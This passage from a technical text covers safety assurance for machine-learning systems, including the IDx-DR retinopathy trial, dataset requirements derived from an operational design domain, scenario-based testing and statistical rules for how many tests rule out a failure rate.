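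Another 33 participants had a grading but no diagnosis from the system, because their images weren't good enough. Ten of them had the disease. If a clinic sent these patients home, the system would have found 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. If the clinic referred them all, it would catch the ten but also make 23 unnecessary appointments. The effective sensitivity therefore depends on what staff do with poor images. Handling such images later became a serious problem for another retinopathy system in Thai clinics.

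The misses were mostly among the less severe cases. The system detected all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy, and 37 of the 38 people whose retinopathy threatened their sight. A single sensitivity figure gives a missed early case the same weight as a missed sight-threatening one, so these separate results are among the most reassuring in the trial.

The pass mark depended heavily on the choice of comparison. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. A pass mark based on human performance could have been anywhere in that range, which was entirely below the 85% used in the trial. An almost identical version of the system had achieved 97% on a laboratory dataset, and the system would have failed the trial if the company had based the pass mark on that result. Experts had graded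 the laboratory dataset using the same images that the system saw, but in the trial they graded photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, so they could find disease that was outside the system's images.

The FDA created a new device category for the system. Its rule for this category, as the consultancy Innolitics reproduces it, requires manufacturers to base software verification and validation on "a comprehensive hazard analysis", much as AMLAS does. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* also calls for a description of the patients and clinical environment in the manufacturer's tests. These requirements let a clinic compare its own patients with those in the trial, just as the town can compare its weather with the shuttle's ODD, but they don't set a minimum sensitivity.

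Later developers have kept the same target condition. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a competing system, with over 1,200 patients in total, that looked for more than mild retinopathy in people without a previous diagnosis. Sharing a target condition makes the systems easier to compare, provided that the reference gradings are similar.

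Changing the equipment can mean repeating the work. The makers of IDx-DR kept the same disease and intended patients but moved to a cheaper handheld camera, which took one image per eye instead of two and covered less of the retina. Results from the old camera couldn't show what the new one would miss. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the resulting study at eight primary care sites in 2023, for which the FDA again gave input on the endpoints and the statistical tests.

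## Deriving data requirements from the domain

A pass mark such as "miss at most 2% of pedestrians" means little until someone specifies the images used to test the detector. The improved shuttle's ODD covers distributor and minor roads by day in rain below 2.5 mm/h. The manufacturer has to turn each attribute into instructions for the people who collect and label the images.

For rainfall, the people collecting the data need to know which images count (relevance), which rates between 0 and 2.5 mm/h to look for (completeness), how to measure the rain in each image (accuracy), and what share of the images should show rain (balance). *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) set out these four properties for safety work, and Paterson and colleagues still use them.

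### Four kinds of data requirement

Relevant data match the place where the system will be used and the equipment it will use. Complete data include the domain's conditions in suitable combinations. Accurate data have correct measurements and labels. Balance concerns how many samples of each class or feature the dataset contains. An engineer can assess balance from the dataset alone, but must compare the dataset with the domain to assess completeness.

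Here is how the rainfall attribute might produce one requirement of each kind, with a weaker version beside it. The numbers are invented.

| Property | Can be checked | Only sounds as if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Every image comes from the shuttle's camera model, mounted at the shuttle's height, in rain below 2.5 mm/h | All images are sufficiently representative of operation in light rain |
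| Completeness | Each road type has images from at least 20 separate drives in each of three rainfall bands | The data cover all rain conditions in the ODD |
| Accuracy | Each rainfall value is a one-minute average from a gauge within 200 metres of the camera | Rainfall labels are correct |
| Balance | Between 40% and 60% of training images show rain | The dataset has no weather bias |

Even good guidance can contain requirements that are hard to check. Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example requires images to be "sufficiently representative" of those from the vehicle's camera, a phrase that the EU's AI Act also uses. The developers used a different camera and justified it by its comparable performance and identical resolution. A reviewer can verify the resolution, but can't verify comparable performance without a tolerance for properties such as field of view and image noise. The example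 also requires every sign to be one found on UK roads, which is much easier to check because a reviewer can compare the labels with an official list.

The example's completeness requirement calls for samples of "each viable combination" of six features. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign have three each, which gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. Someone must list the combinations that aren't viable before anyone can tell whether the dataset meets the requirement. The team added synthetic rain, which makes up for a shortage in one feature but doesn't show that the dataset contains the required combinations.

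The accuracy requirement is that a box drawn around a stop sign must contain the whole sign, even if part of it is hidden. A box around the entire image would meet this requirement. SMIRK's specification avoids this problem by limiting how much larger than necessary a box can be. A labeller also has to guess where the hidden edge of a sign lies, so the requirement needs a tolerance. Paterson and colleagues describe random checks and staff training as evidence, but the training they mention covers partly hidden vehicles, not signs.

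Health data have similar problems. *Training and test data specification* (2023), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists 50 items that a dataset specification must state or define. Some are easy to verify, such as the device that took the measurements. Another is "data bias factors, if any", which a developer who never looked for bias can satisfy by writing "none known". None of the 50 items covers which patients or clinics the data should represent. The last item, on test data quality, lists training and testing on the same dataset as an example, though a model could then score well by memorising the answers.

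Balance can also conflict with representativeness. If 5% of the shuttle's journeys are in rain, a representative dataset is 5% wet, while a dataset balanced between wet and dry is 50% wet. The manufacturer probably wants plenty of wet images, to train the detector and to measure its error rate in rain precisely. It can then weight the wet and dry error rates by 5% and 95% to estimate the overall error rate. A data requirement should therefore specify whether it applies to training or test data, and which distribution the data should follow.

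### Checking a runway dataset

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, tried to verify requirements like these on real data. Their ML component finds the runway in images from a camera on the nose of a landing aircraft. The ODD starts from six geometric ranges that together form an approach cone. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point and no more than 4 degrees to either side.

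Labelling enough real images would have cost too much, so the team generated most of the dataset with Google Earth Studio and added frames from landing videos on YouTube. To check completeness, they plotted the aircraft's position in each synthetic image and found positions throughout the cone, at airports around the world. But covering the cone doesn't ensure that every image falls inside it, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) later found only 64% of the training images inside the ODD.

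Google Earth Studio couldn't produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. The team judged that this limitation wasn't critical and restricted the ODD to clear daylight, so the data determined the domain instead of the reverse. This is an honest way to handle missing data if the airline learns about the restriction. The team later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary the weather and light, as a second source and considered the restriction obsolete.

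Cappi and colleagues' check of representativeness is weaker. They assumed that the test set faithfully represents the ODD, then compared the training set with it. Much of the test set came from the same image generator, so close agreement partly reflects the generator's consistency. The comparison with real footage was more informative. In real images, the runway tended to appear lower and further to the right, apparently because of where the cameras were mounted in the cockpits. They leave for future work whether synthetic images are similar enough to real ones.

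### Kaakai and colleagues' data categories

Requirements for each attribute don't distinguish between ordinary conditions and those at the limits of the domain. Kaakai and colleagues sort data by position relative to the ODD. Nominal data lie in its interior. An edge case has one attribute at its limit, and a corner case has two or more. (Their formal definition of a corner case requires only "at least one", which would include every edge case, but all their examples have two.) An outlier lies outside the ODD. An inlier appears to lie inside it only because of an error in handling the data. Novelty, as before, means data that fit the ODD only because the ODD lacks an attribute.

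Their take-off example shows what each category means for developers. In it, the model's ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from sea level to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Example | Training and testing | System design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | Train on such data, then test on unseen points | Watch for drift, and switch to another function where the model is weak |
| Edge case | Mach 0.1 at sea level | Test that the model still behaves correctly | Monitor extreme values and have a fallback |
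| Feasible corner case | Mach 0.4 at sea level | Test as for edge cases | Monitor as for edge cases |
| Outlier | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft | Exclude from training, but study it in case the ODD is too small | Block the input or send it to another function |
| Inlier | The same point, wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft | Find and remove it with data checks | Compare inputs from dissimilar sources |
| Novelty | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, at an air temperature unlike that in the training data | Look for the missing attribute | Check that outputs stay within a safe range |

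Some corners can't occur. For example, an aircraft at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet would have to be standing on a runway at that altitude, and no such runway exists. Kaakai and colleagues class these corners as outliers, so nobody needs to collect data for them.

In the novelty example, the same Mach number and altitude can describe different flying conditions because sound travels faster in warm air. The ODD doesn't mention temperature, so the model treats the input as ordinary and gives a response suited to Mach 0.225.

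An input's category also depends on which part of the system the engineer is considering. The component around the model also accepts altitudes below sea level, so Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the component. A test team given a list of "edge cases" therefore needs to know which ODD the list's author used.

For the shuttle, rain just under 2.5 mm/h on a bright day is effectively an edge case. If the light is also barely above 2,000 lux, it is a corner case. Few such images will be collected by chance, so the data requirements must specify them. Fog is an outlier, and foggy images don't belong in the pedestrian detector's training data, but the component that recognises fog needs them. A requirement that bans fog from "the dataset" would therefore be a mistake. If a faulty light meter records 900 lux as 9,000, a picture taken at dusk is labelled as broad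 daylight and becomes an inlier. Low sun, which is still missing from the ODD, probably counts as novelty.

Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring in service may not detect novelty. They reason that engineers who could detect it would already have made the relevant feature an ODD attribute. This argument is a little too strong, since software can flag an image as unusual even when nobody can say why. But it explains why they put most of the effort into identifying attributes before training. The categories came from an aviation standards committee, and the paper illustrates them without testing whether they lead to safer models.

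### Labelling each sample

Engineers need each sample's attribute values to compare a dataset with an ODD. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde et al., 2022) recommends a dataset specification that maps the ODD to a full list of attributes, which are then used to describe every sample. The specification also states which data elements are mandatory and how to verify them.

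Driving datasets rarely come with all these labels. In *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues point out that developers often collect samples ad hoc, which leaves a gap between a real-world concept and how the dataset represents it. In a later paper, *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation*, Barzamini, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that ODD attributes are often too ambiguous for anyone to confirm that a dataset contains them. "Lane markings", for instance, could be solid, dashed, double or worn away.

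FODSE, a semi-automated method, uses AI models to refine each attribute into a more detailed specification and then look for that attribute in images. On two widely used driving datasets, it classified an extended set of lane-marking variants with up to 96.8% accuracy and road users with up to 97.8%. Experts who assessed the method confirmed that it reduced ambiguity. The study evaluates descriptions and labels, so it doesn't show that a detector trained on the checked data would be safer.

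Accuracy of about 97% can be too low for counting rare conditions, even though it is impressive for this task. Suppose 100 images out of 10,000 show worn lane markings, and a labelling tool is right 96.8% of the time whether or not the markings are worn. It correctly labels about 97 of the 100, and wrongly labels about 317 of the other 9,900 as worn. The developer counts 414 images of worn markings, but fewer than a quarter of them actually show worn markings.

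In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of error on 202,599 celebrity portraits that already had attribute labels. They relabelled the portraits using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP labelled 7,393 portraits as women wearing hats, compared with 2,947 in the original labels. The researchers then had people check 60 samples per attribute and used the results to correct CLIP's count to 4,435.

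The false labels also hid a weakness in the image classifier that the researchers were testing. It failed to recognise a person in 69% of the pictures of women in hats, often classifying the image as an "artifact" instead. Among the pictures that CLIP had labelled as women in hats, the failure rate was only 38%, because many were easier pictures without hats. The correction raised the estimate to 61%. For the shuttle, it would be sensible to have people inspect a sample of images from every rare condition, or all of them if a condition has only a few dozen.

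### Filling in labels from maps and weather records

If a dataset includes the time and position of each recording, some attributes can come from other sources. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, use this to plan a dataset for lorries in and around Darmstadt, Germany. They derive a target ODD from the situations that a lorry should handle, work out the "recorded ODD" of existing datasets, and compare the two. The gaps determine where to record next. They repeat the comparison after each round of recording until the coverage is adequate, but they don't set a numerical threshold for this.

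Road features come from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, and weather from Open-Meteo, which derives past conditions from meteorological models. A map entry can be out of date, and modelled weather may differ from the weather the vehicle drove through. A five-minute shower on one street could be missing from the record, which matters if the ODD has a boundary at 2.5 mm/h of rain. Temporary changes such as road works are even harder to find data for, because datasets rarely label them and no equivalent map shows where to go to record them. The researchers expect to record these when they come across them.

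A search of the 19,981 road segments within 10 kilometres of a central square in Darmstadt found 33 roundabouts that lorries can use, once segments of the same roundabout were merged. A similar search along the routes of two existing datasets found four roundabouts in nuScenes, recorded from a car in Boston and Singapore, and ten in TruckScenes, recorded from a lorry in Bavaria. The Darmstadt search area also had 49 suitable tram crossings, mostly in the neighbouring town of Griesheim.

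This is a practical way to choose routes, but the roundabout comparison is uneven because it sets 33 that a lorry could visit against 4 and 10 that vehicles did visit. The count also leaves out weather and light, so all 33 could be recorded in the same conditions. The search excludes roads that are open to lorries only for deliveries, although deliveries are much of a lorry's work in a city. The team has since recorded selected scenes with a lorry and published a sample, but hasn't yet reported whether the new data improve a detector.

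### Counting combinations of light, rain and road type

Suppose the town wants the shuttle to run on winter mornings and evenings, so the manufacturer extends the ODD to include night. It sets three quotas for its 10,000 images: at least 30% at night, at least 30% in rain and at least 30% at junctions. The collectors deliver these (invented) counts:

| Light | Rain | Between junctions | At junctions |
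|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Day | Light rain | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| Night | Dry | 1,300 | 1,500 |
| Night | Light rain | 1,200 | 0 |

The dataset has 10,000 images, with 4,000 at night, 4,000 in rain and 4,000 at junctions, so it comfortably meets the quota for each condition. But it has no images of a junction on a rainy night, when headlights reflect off the road and people in dark coats cross from several directions. If light, rain and road type were independent, about 640 images (40% × 40% × 40% of the total) would show this combination.

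Quotas for pairs of attributes wouldn't have revealed the gap either. The dataset has 1,200 images of wet nights, 1,500 of junctions at night and 1,300 of junctions in rain. The empty cell shows up only when all three attributes are counted together. The definition of representativeness that Cappi and colleagues adopt has the same weakness. It requires the distribution of "each parameter" to match the specification, so a dataset could meet it and still leave out a combination.

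Full cells can be misleading too. At ten images per second, 1,200 images amount to two minutes of driving, so all the images of wet nights might come from one street on one evening. Cappi and colleagues raise a similar concern about taking thousands of near-identical images of each runway. A quota should therefore also set a minimum number of separate drives and places.

When a cell is empty, the manufacturer can collect the missing images, generate them, exclude the combination from the ODD or justify leaving the cell empty. The last option suits impossible combinations, such as steady rain on a dry open road. Excluding wet junctions at night would mean cancelling the service on wet nights, because the shuttle can't reach the hospital without crossing junctions.

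Generating the images is easier than waiting for rain, but they may lack things that accompany rain. If software adds streaks and puddles to pictures taken on dry nights, the pedestrians still won't have umbrellas or raised hoods. The cell would then meet its quota with several hundred images that don't show what people look like in the rain.

### Tracing samples to clauses and back

Counting the samples for each clause of the operational design domain (ODD) reveals gaps at the time of the count. If each clause is linked to its samples, engineers can repeat the check whenever the ODD or the dataset changes. According to Cappi and colleagues, aviation's forthcoming process standard for ML calls for such links in both directions. Tracing from clauses to samples reveals missing data, and tracing from samples to clauses reveals data that match no clause.

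Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes a formal method for this. Each scenario combines a model of how the vehicle can move, similar models for the other road users, and a description of the surroundings. Logical constraints remove implausible combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway. A "support function" then maps each scenario to the samples that show it. If *S* is the set of scenarios and *D* the dataset, the main checks could be written as follows:

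- for every scenario *s* in *S*, support(*s*) contains at least *n* samples
- every sample in *D* belongs to support(*s*) for at least one *s*

With *n* = 1, the first check is a basic test of completeness. A larger *n* corresponds to what Rabe calls sufficient support, and a separate property is how evenly the samples represent the ODD. Developers would then add samples where support is too low and remove those that no scenario needs. Rabe notes that a dataset covering every individual dimension only partially satisfies the scenarios, as the empty cell above illustrates.

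The summary of Rabe's doctoral proposal mentions large reductions in dataset size with no loss of performance, but Rabe lists the tests of this on three public driving datasets (KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes) among the next steps. The hardest part may be choosing how finely to divide the scenarios, because if they are too broad, one image counts as support for a clause it barely illustrates, and if they are too narrow, most will have no support.

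The links would be useful to the shuttle's manufacturer even in a simple form, such as a spreadsheet. If the manufacturer lowers the daylight limit from 2,000 to 700 lux so that patients can get home on December afternoons, every clause that applies in daylight will need images between 700 and 2,000 lux, and the links show which clauses have none. They also show which images match no clause in the shuttle's ODD, such as a picture of a coned-off lane. An engineer can then remove the picture, give it to the team that builds the road-works detector, or ask whether the ODD should include road works.

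### Attributes that nobody listed

All of these checks use attributes people thought of, such as rain and road type. A model learns from pixels, and its errors may depend on something nobody listed. For example, SMIRK's safety cage rejected a construction worker, probably because of his clothes.

Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find weaknesses only along the dimensions they chose. They compared it with three methods that don't need named attributes and instead group images that a neural network represents similarly. One of these, Spotlight, found a group of 4,050 portraits in which the classifier was wrong 92% of the time. Its error rate was about 6% overall and 69% for women in hats. The Spotlight group overlapped only modestly with the five worst groups defined by the named attributes, which suggests that the list of attributes missed something important. However,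 the 92% figure is high partly because Spotlight uses the classifier's errors to form its groups.

Spotlight doesn't describe what the 4,050 portraits had in common, and when the researchers inspected samples from the groups that the three methods found, they struggled to identify what made each group distinctive. Without knowing what a group contains, a developer can't send a camera team to collect more images like it, and an operator can't avoid the conditions it represents, as the town can by cancelling a journey because of fog.

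Named attributes are therefore still necessary, but the manufacturer can add data selected in other ways. It could record ordinary journeys on the town's route and keep a random sample of the images. Umbrellas, walking frames and reflections in the hospital's glass doors would then appear about as often as they do in service, even if no clause mentions them. The manufacturer could also have people review images on which the detector fails or is unsure. If many of these show umbrellas, the engineers can add umbrellas to the list of attributes and count them like the others.

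Cappi and colleagues suggest also working from the model's correct answers. They divide the features of an image into those a person needs to recognise a runway, such as its shape and main markings, those that help, such as tyre marks, and those that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the surrounding vegetation. Explanation software can estimate which features the model used. If the model relied on the vegetation, the developers know they need images of runways in different seasons and landscapes. This depends on the explanations being right, and Gannamaneni and colleagues caution that such methods aren't always robust or consistent.

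A more basic limit of extra selection is that it can only choose from recorded images. Random journeys rarely capture rare events, and searching for the detector's mistakes requires correct labels or some other sign of error. If the manufacturer did all its recording in summer, no selection method will find images of the valley on December afternoons.

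## Choosing test cases and deciding how many are enough

According to the town's narrative, patients often cross in front of the shuttle near the hospital, and some walk very slowly. Engineers could stage that situation in millions of ways, varying the rain, the light, the speeds and the people. The manufacturer can run only some of these tests, so it needs a way to choose them and a rule for when to stop testing.

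### From a sentence to a runnable test

An ODD gives the conditions in which a vehicle may drive, but not what it must be able to do there. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) give an illustrative list of 21 such behaviours, including merging onto a highway and making an unprotected left turn. They pair these behaviours with the ODD's conditions, and each pairing gives a family of scenarios. For the shuttle, pairing "give way to a pedestrian" with "wet minor road in daylight" gives the hospital crossing.

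Engineers then add detail in stages. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels. A functional scenario uses words, a logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter one value. In 2021 another German group added the abstract scenario, which sits between functional and logical and states constraints in a formal language. The hospital crossing might look like this at each level (with the abstract version put back into words):

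| Level | The hospital crossing |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a wet day, a patient walks slowly across the road outside the hospital as the shuttle approaches |
| Abstract | Rain is falling and the road is wet. A pedestrian starts at the kerb ahead of the shuttle and, at some later moment, is in its lane before it has passed |
| Logical | Rain 0.1 to 2.4 mm/h, light 2,100 to 20,000 lux, shuttle speed 5 to 15 mph, walking speed 0.3 to 1.2 m/s, shuttle 10 to 40 m away when the pedestrian steps out |
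| Concrete | Rain 1.8 mm/h, light 9,000 lux, shuttle speed 14 mph, walking speed 0.5 m/s, shuttle 25 m away |

In the concrete version, the shuttle would reach the crossing point in four seconds if it didn't brake. A pedestrian with two metres to walk to the middle of the lane would get there at the same time. To turn this into a test case, the engineer adds the expected behaviour (for example, the shuttle stops at least two metres short) and the equipment, such as a simulator or a test track.

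Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, explain that a logical scenario lists everything that may vary, while an abstract one states what must be true and leaves the rest open. The abstract crossing therefore includes a patient who stops halfway, turns back for a dropped glove and sets off again. The logical version above doesn't, and an engineer would need to add parameters to describe that behaviour. Neurohr and colleagues prove that a short abstract scenario can describe a set of cases whose logical description doubles in size with every time step. However, software has to solve an abstract scenario's constraints to find a runnable case, and for some formal languages no algorithm can always do this. With a logical scenario, drawing thousands of cases from the ranges usually takes seconds.

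Ten values for each of the five parameters in the logical version give 100,000 concrete scenarios, all from one sentence of the narrative. Even a grid this fine can miss the worst case. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites a demonstration that grids miss scenarios more critical than the ones they include. If the bus shelter hides the pedestrian from the camera only when the shuttle is between 21 and 23 metres away, a grid with steps of three metres or more could skip that range.

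### Covering combinations

Suppose the manufacturer describes its test conditions with eight attributes and divides each into five values. That gives 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, which is too many to stage. But eight attributes form only 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 28 × 25 = 700 value pairs. Each test contains 28 of them, so covering all 700 takes at least 25 tests. In practice, software can generate a set of a few dozen tests that covers them all.

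Engineers call such a set a covering array. It is a good trade-off if one or two conditions are enough to trigger most failures. *TestifAI* (2026) identifies this as the assumption behind the method. Pairwise testing may miss a failure that needs three conditions. The same eight attributes have 7,000 value triples, and 40 tests can contain at most 2,240 of them. The wet junction at night, which was missing from the shuttle's images, could therefore be missing from its tests too.

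The guarantee also depends on how engineers define the attributes. *M³-Test* (2026) makes this point about tests that alter images and text together. For the shuttle, an engineer could merge rain and light into one attribute with values such as "wet night". Each pairing of this attribute with road type would then specify rain, light and road type, so pairwise testing would have to include the wet junction at night. Merging the attributes would also create a longer list of values and require more tests.

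For ordinary software, one test per combination can be strong evidence. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) describes the assumption behind this, which engineers call the uniformity hypothesis. For example, if a braking system treats all speeds from 30 to 80 km/h alike, a test at 35 km/h gives the same result as a test at 72 km/h.

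A trained detector can pass one test and fail another under the same conditions. If it misses one pedestrian in ten on wet roads at low light, it will still pass a single test in those conditions 90% of the time. Pairwise coverage can show that the team tried every pair of conditions and that the detector doesn't fail badly in most of them, but not how often it fails. The average failure rate over a covering array isn't the failure rate in service, because the array includes rare and common conditions about equally often. Wiesbrock and Großmann concluded from experiments with an object detector that covering combinations was not sufficient.

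### How many clean tests rule out a failure rate

To estimate how often a detector fails, the manufacturer needs random tests and some probability. Suppose the detector fails with probability *p* in each test, independently of the others. The probability of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that is no more than α, then a clean run would be surprising for a detector this bad, and the team can rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher with confidence 1 − α. Solving for *n* gives

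*n* ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*).

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes 2,995 tests without a failure, and ruling out one in ten thousand takes 29,956. The number of tests needed is approximately 3/*p*, where *p* is the failure rate to be ruled out. The 95% means that a detector with the unacceptable rate would pass at most 5% of the time, not that the detector has a 95% chance of being good enough.

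The same calculation works for distance driven. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, go through an example from ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise even when nothing in a vehicle is broken. An emergency-braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The benchmark is the distance that all vehicles travel divided by the number of such collisions. If there were one collision per ten million kilometres (an invented figure), the test fleet would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without any unintended braking. This assumes that events are independent and happen at a constant average rate, so the test routes have to resemble the roads where customers will drive.

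For rarer and more serious events, the required distances are too long to drive. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by Kalra and Paddock, who concluded that road driving alone was not a practical way to demonstrate an automated vehicle's reliability. Scenario-based testing became the main alternative.

### Failures, groups and repeated samples

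Requiring a test with no failures can reject a detector that is well within the limit. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 tests, a detector that fails at half that rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. The manufacturer can instead plan a longer test that allows some failures. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, it needs about 4,740 tests if it allows one failure and about 6,300 if it allows two.

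The team has to choose its test plan before testing starts. Suppose it plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure, and then extends the run to 4,742 in the hope of passing under the one-failure rule. A detector with a true failure rate of exactly one in a thousand now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If the team fixes the detector after a failure, strictly speaking the count starts again at zero, because the fixed detector is a new one.

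The number of tests grows quickly when the claim must hold in every group. Four kinds of pedestrian (children, unaided adults, people with walking frames and wheelchair users) and three bands of rain make 12 groups, which need 12 × 2,995 = 35,940 clean tests. The confidence level for each group can stay at 95%, because a detector that is too weak in any one group still has at most a 5% chance of passing. But even a detector that fails only once in 10,000 tests in every group, ten times better than required, has less than a 3% chance of a clean run in all 12. If the claim only has to hold for each kind of pedestrian and for each band of rain separately, every test counts towards both a kind of pedestrian and a band of rain, and 11,980 well-distributed tests are enough.

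An overall failure rate can hide poor performance on one group. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) imagines a detector that is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on a railway track. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but people with dark skin are missed at twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit has to apply to each group. Confirming it for one group would take about 300 million independent tests without a failure, which is only conceivable in simulation.

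The hardest assumption to meet in these calculations is that the tests are independent. At ten images per second, the shuttle's camera records 2,995 images in five minutes. If each pedestrian appears in 50 of them, the images show only 60 people. In the worst case, the detector gets all 50 images of a person right or all 50 wrong, so the team effectively has 60 tests, which rule out only failure rates above 4.9%. Usually the results for one person are only partly correlated. A common correction divides the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per person and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 50 images per person and a correlation of 0.3, the 2,995 images are equivalent to about 190 independent ones.

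SMIRK, the simulated braking system, is an extreme case because all its test images of men showed the same construction worker. For a claim about men in general, the sample size is 1, and one success rules out only failure rates above 95%.

### One classifier, two test results

Even a large number of independent tests can give the wrong answer if they come from the wrong mix of conditions. Wiesbrock's report, from September 2026, illustrates this with an image classifier that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The supplier promises a customer in Germany that it will be right 90% of the time, and the customer hires two testers to check. Each uses 1,000 images:

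| | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Pictures in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would accept the classifier and the second would reject it, although both ran their tests correctly. Both could have reached 90.7% by weighting their results for cats and dogs by the share of each in Germany. They would need to know those shares, which are easy to find for two animals but hard to find for the situations that occur on a railway or in a town.

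Wiesbrock's solution is a probabilistically extended ontology, or PEON. An ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur in the ODD, with their properties and relations. It divides all possible situations into classes, such as "heavy rain, urban line, signal at red", and a PEON adds the probability of each class. Nobody could enter millions of these probabilities by hand, so the modeller supplies two simpler kinds of information, and software calculates the probabilities from them.

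The modeller first enters marginal frequencies, meaning how often each value occurs regardless of everything else. Weather services publish how often it rains, for example. The modeller then describes the dependencies. Suppose a quarter of the shuttle's journeys start before nine in the morning, a tenth of all journeys meet fog, and fog never lasts past nine (all invented). Those facts leave only one possible joint distribution:

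| | Fog | No fog |
|---|---|---|
| Before nine | 10% | 15% |
| After nine | 0% | 75% |

If the modeller had treated fog and time of day as independent, they would have estimated that only 2.5% of journeys take place in fog before nine, and the test set would have contained a quarter as many of these journeys as it should.

With more than two values per attribute, many joint distributions usually fit the same facts, and the software has to choose. Temperature and time of day are Wiesbrock's example. The modeller draws a curve *F*(*t*) for the typical temperature *T* at time *t*, lowest at night and highest around midday. Among all joint distributions with the right marginal frequencies, the software finds the one that keeps temperatures closest to the curve on average, by minimising

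Σ |*T* − *F*(*t*)| × *p*(*T*, *t*).

This is a standard problem in mathematics called optimal transport. Real temperatures scatter around any curve, so the modeller can also add noise. The software spreads some probability to neighbouring values, then rescales the table until the marginal frequencies are right again. The result is a Bayesian network, a set of linked conditional probabilities from which a computer can draw random test cases.

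The main weakness is that the chosen joint distribution may not be the real one. It fits the frequencies and stays close to the curve, but a modeller still has to compare it with records of which conditions occur together. The marginal frequencies also take priority over the rules. If fog affected 30% of journeys and only 25% started before nine, at least 5% of journeys would have to be foggy and start after nine, even if a rule limited fog to earlier journeys. Wiesbrock's method would return the best available compromise, so the modeller should check the finished table for combinations that the rules exclude.

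### The train-operation example

The report applies the method to an automatic train. Each track in the model has three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. The model tends to give high-speed lines long, nearly straight sections and urban lines short, tightly curved ones. It also includes weather, three of four possible signal types, roads that cross the track, stations, woods, and cars on the roads.

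The software first selects an abstract case, such as "five sections, the first short and curved to the left". It then picks exact values from the range that each word stands for. For instance, a "fast" vehicle travels at between 50 and 150 km/h, so the software might pick 87 km/h. Finally, it joins the sections into a smooth track and shows the scene as a simple animation, so that railway staff can object if it looks wrong.

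This shows that the model can produce varied and plausible scenes, but Wiesbrock doesn't report using it to measure a detector, and leaves a comparison with conventional methods for later. Several parts of the model are placeholders. The cars' movements don't depend on the crossing, though real drivers slow down as they approach one, and the vehicle frequencies are uniform. A test based on these scenes therefore wouldn't estimate performance on a real railway. There is still some evidence that the approach is worthwhile, because in earlier experiments rough statistical models gave significantly better results than combinatorial selection.

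### Rules for stopping

With a PEON, the modeller has to know when to stop dividing situations into finer classes, and the tester has to know when to stop testing.

Wiesbrock adapts the uniformity hypothesis to the choice of classes. The modeller should keep dividing classes until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each one. Cats, for example, might need dividing into striped and black if the classifier fails more often on black ones. He admits that teams can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the classes as fine as possible. But each finer class occurs less often, so more data is needed to cover it. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) reports this effect when motorway traffic is divided into more categories, and also warns that too few categories would group dissimilar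 scenarios.

Wiesbrock offers two formulas for the number of tests. In the first, the team estimates the failure rate *p̂* to within a margin *d*, which takes at least (*z*/*d*)² × *p̂* tests, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The detector passes if *p̂* is below the limit by more than *d*. If there are no failures, *p̂* is zero and the formula gives a minimum of zero tests, so the team should use the second, logarithmic formula instead.

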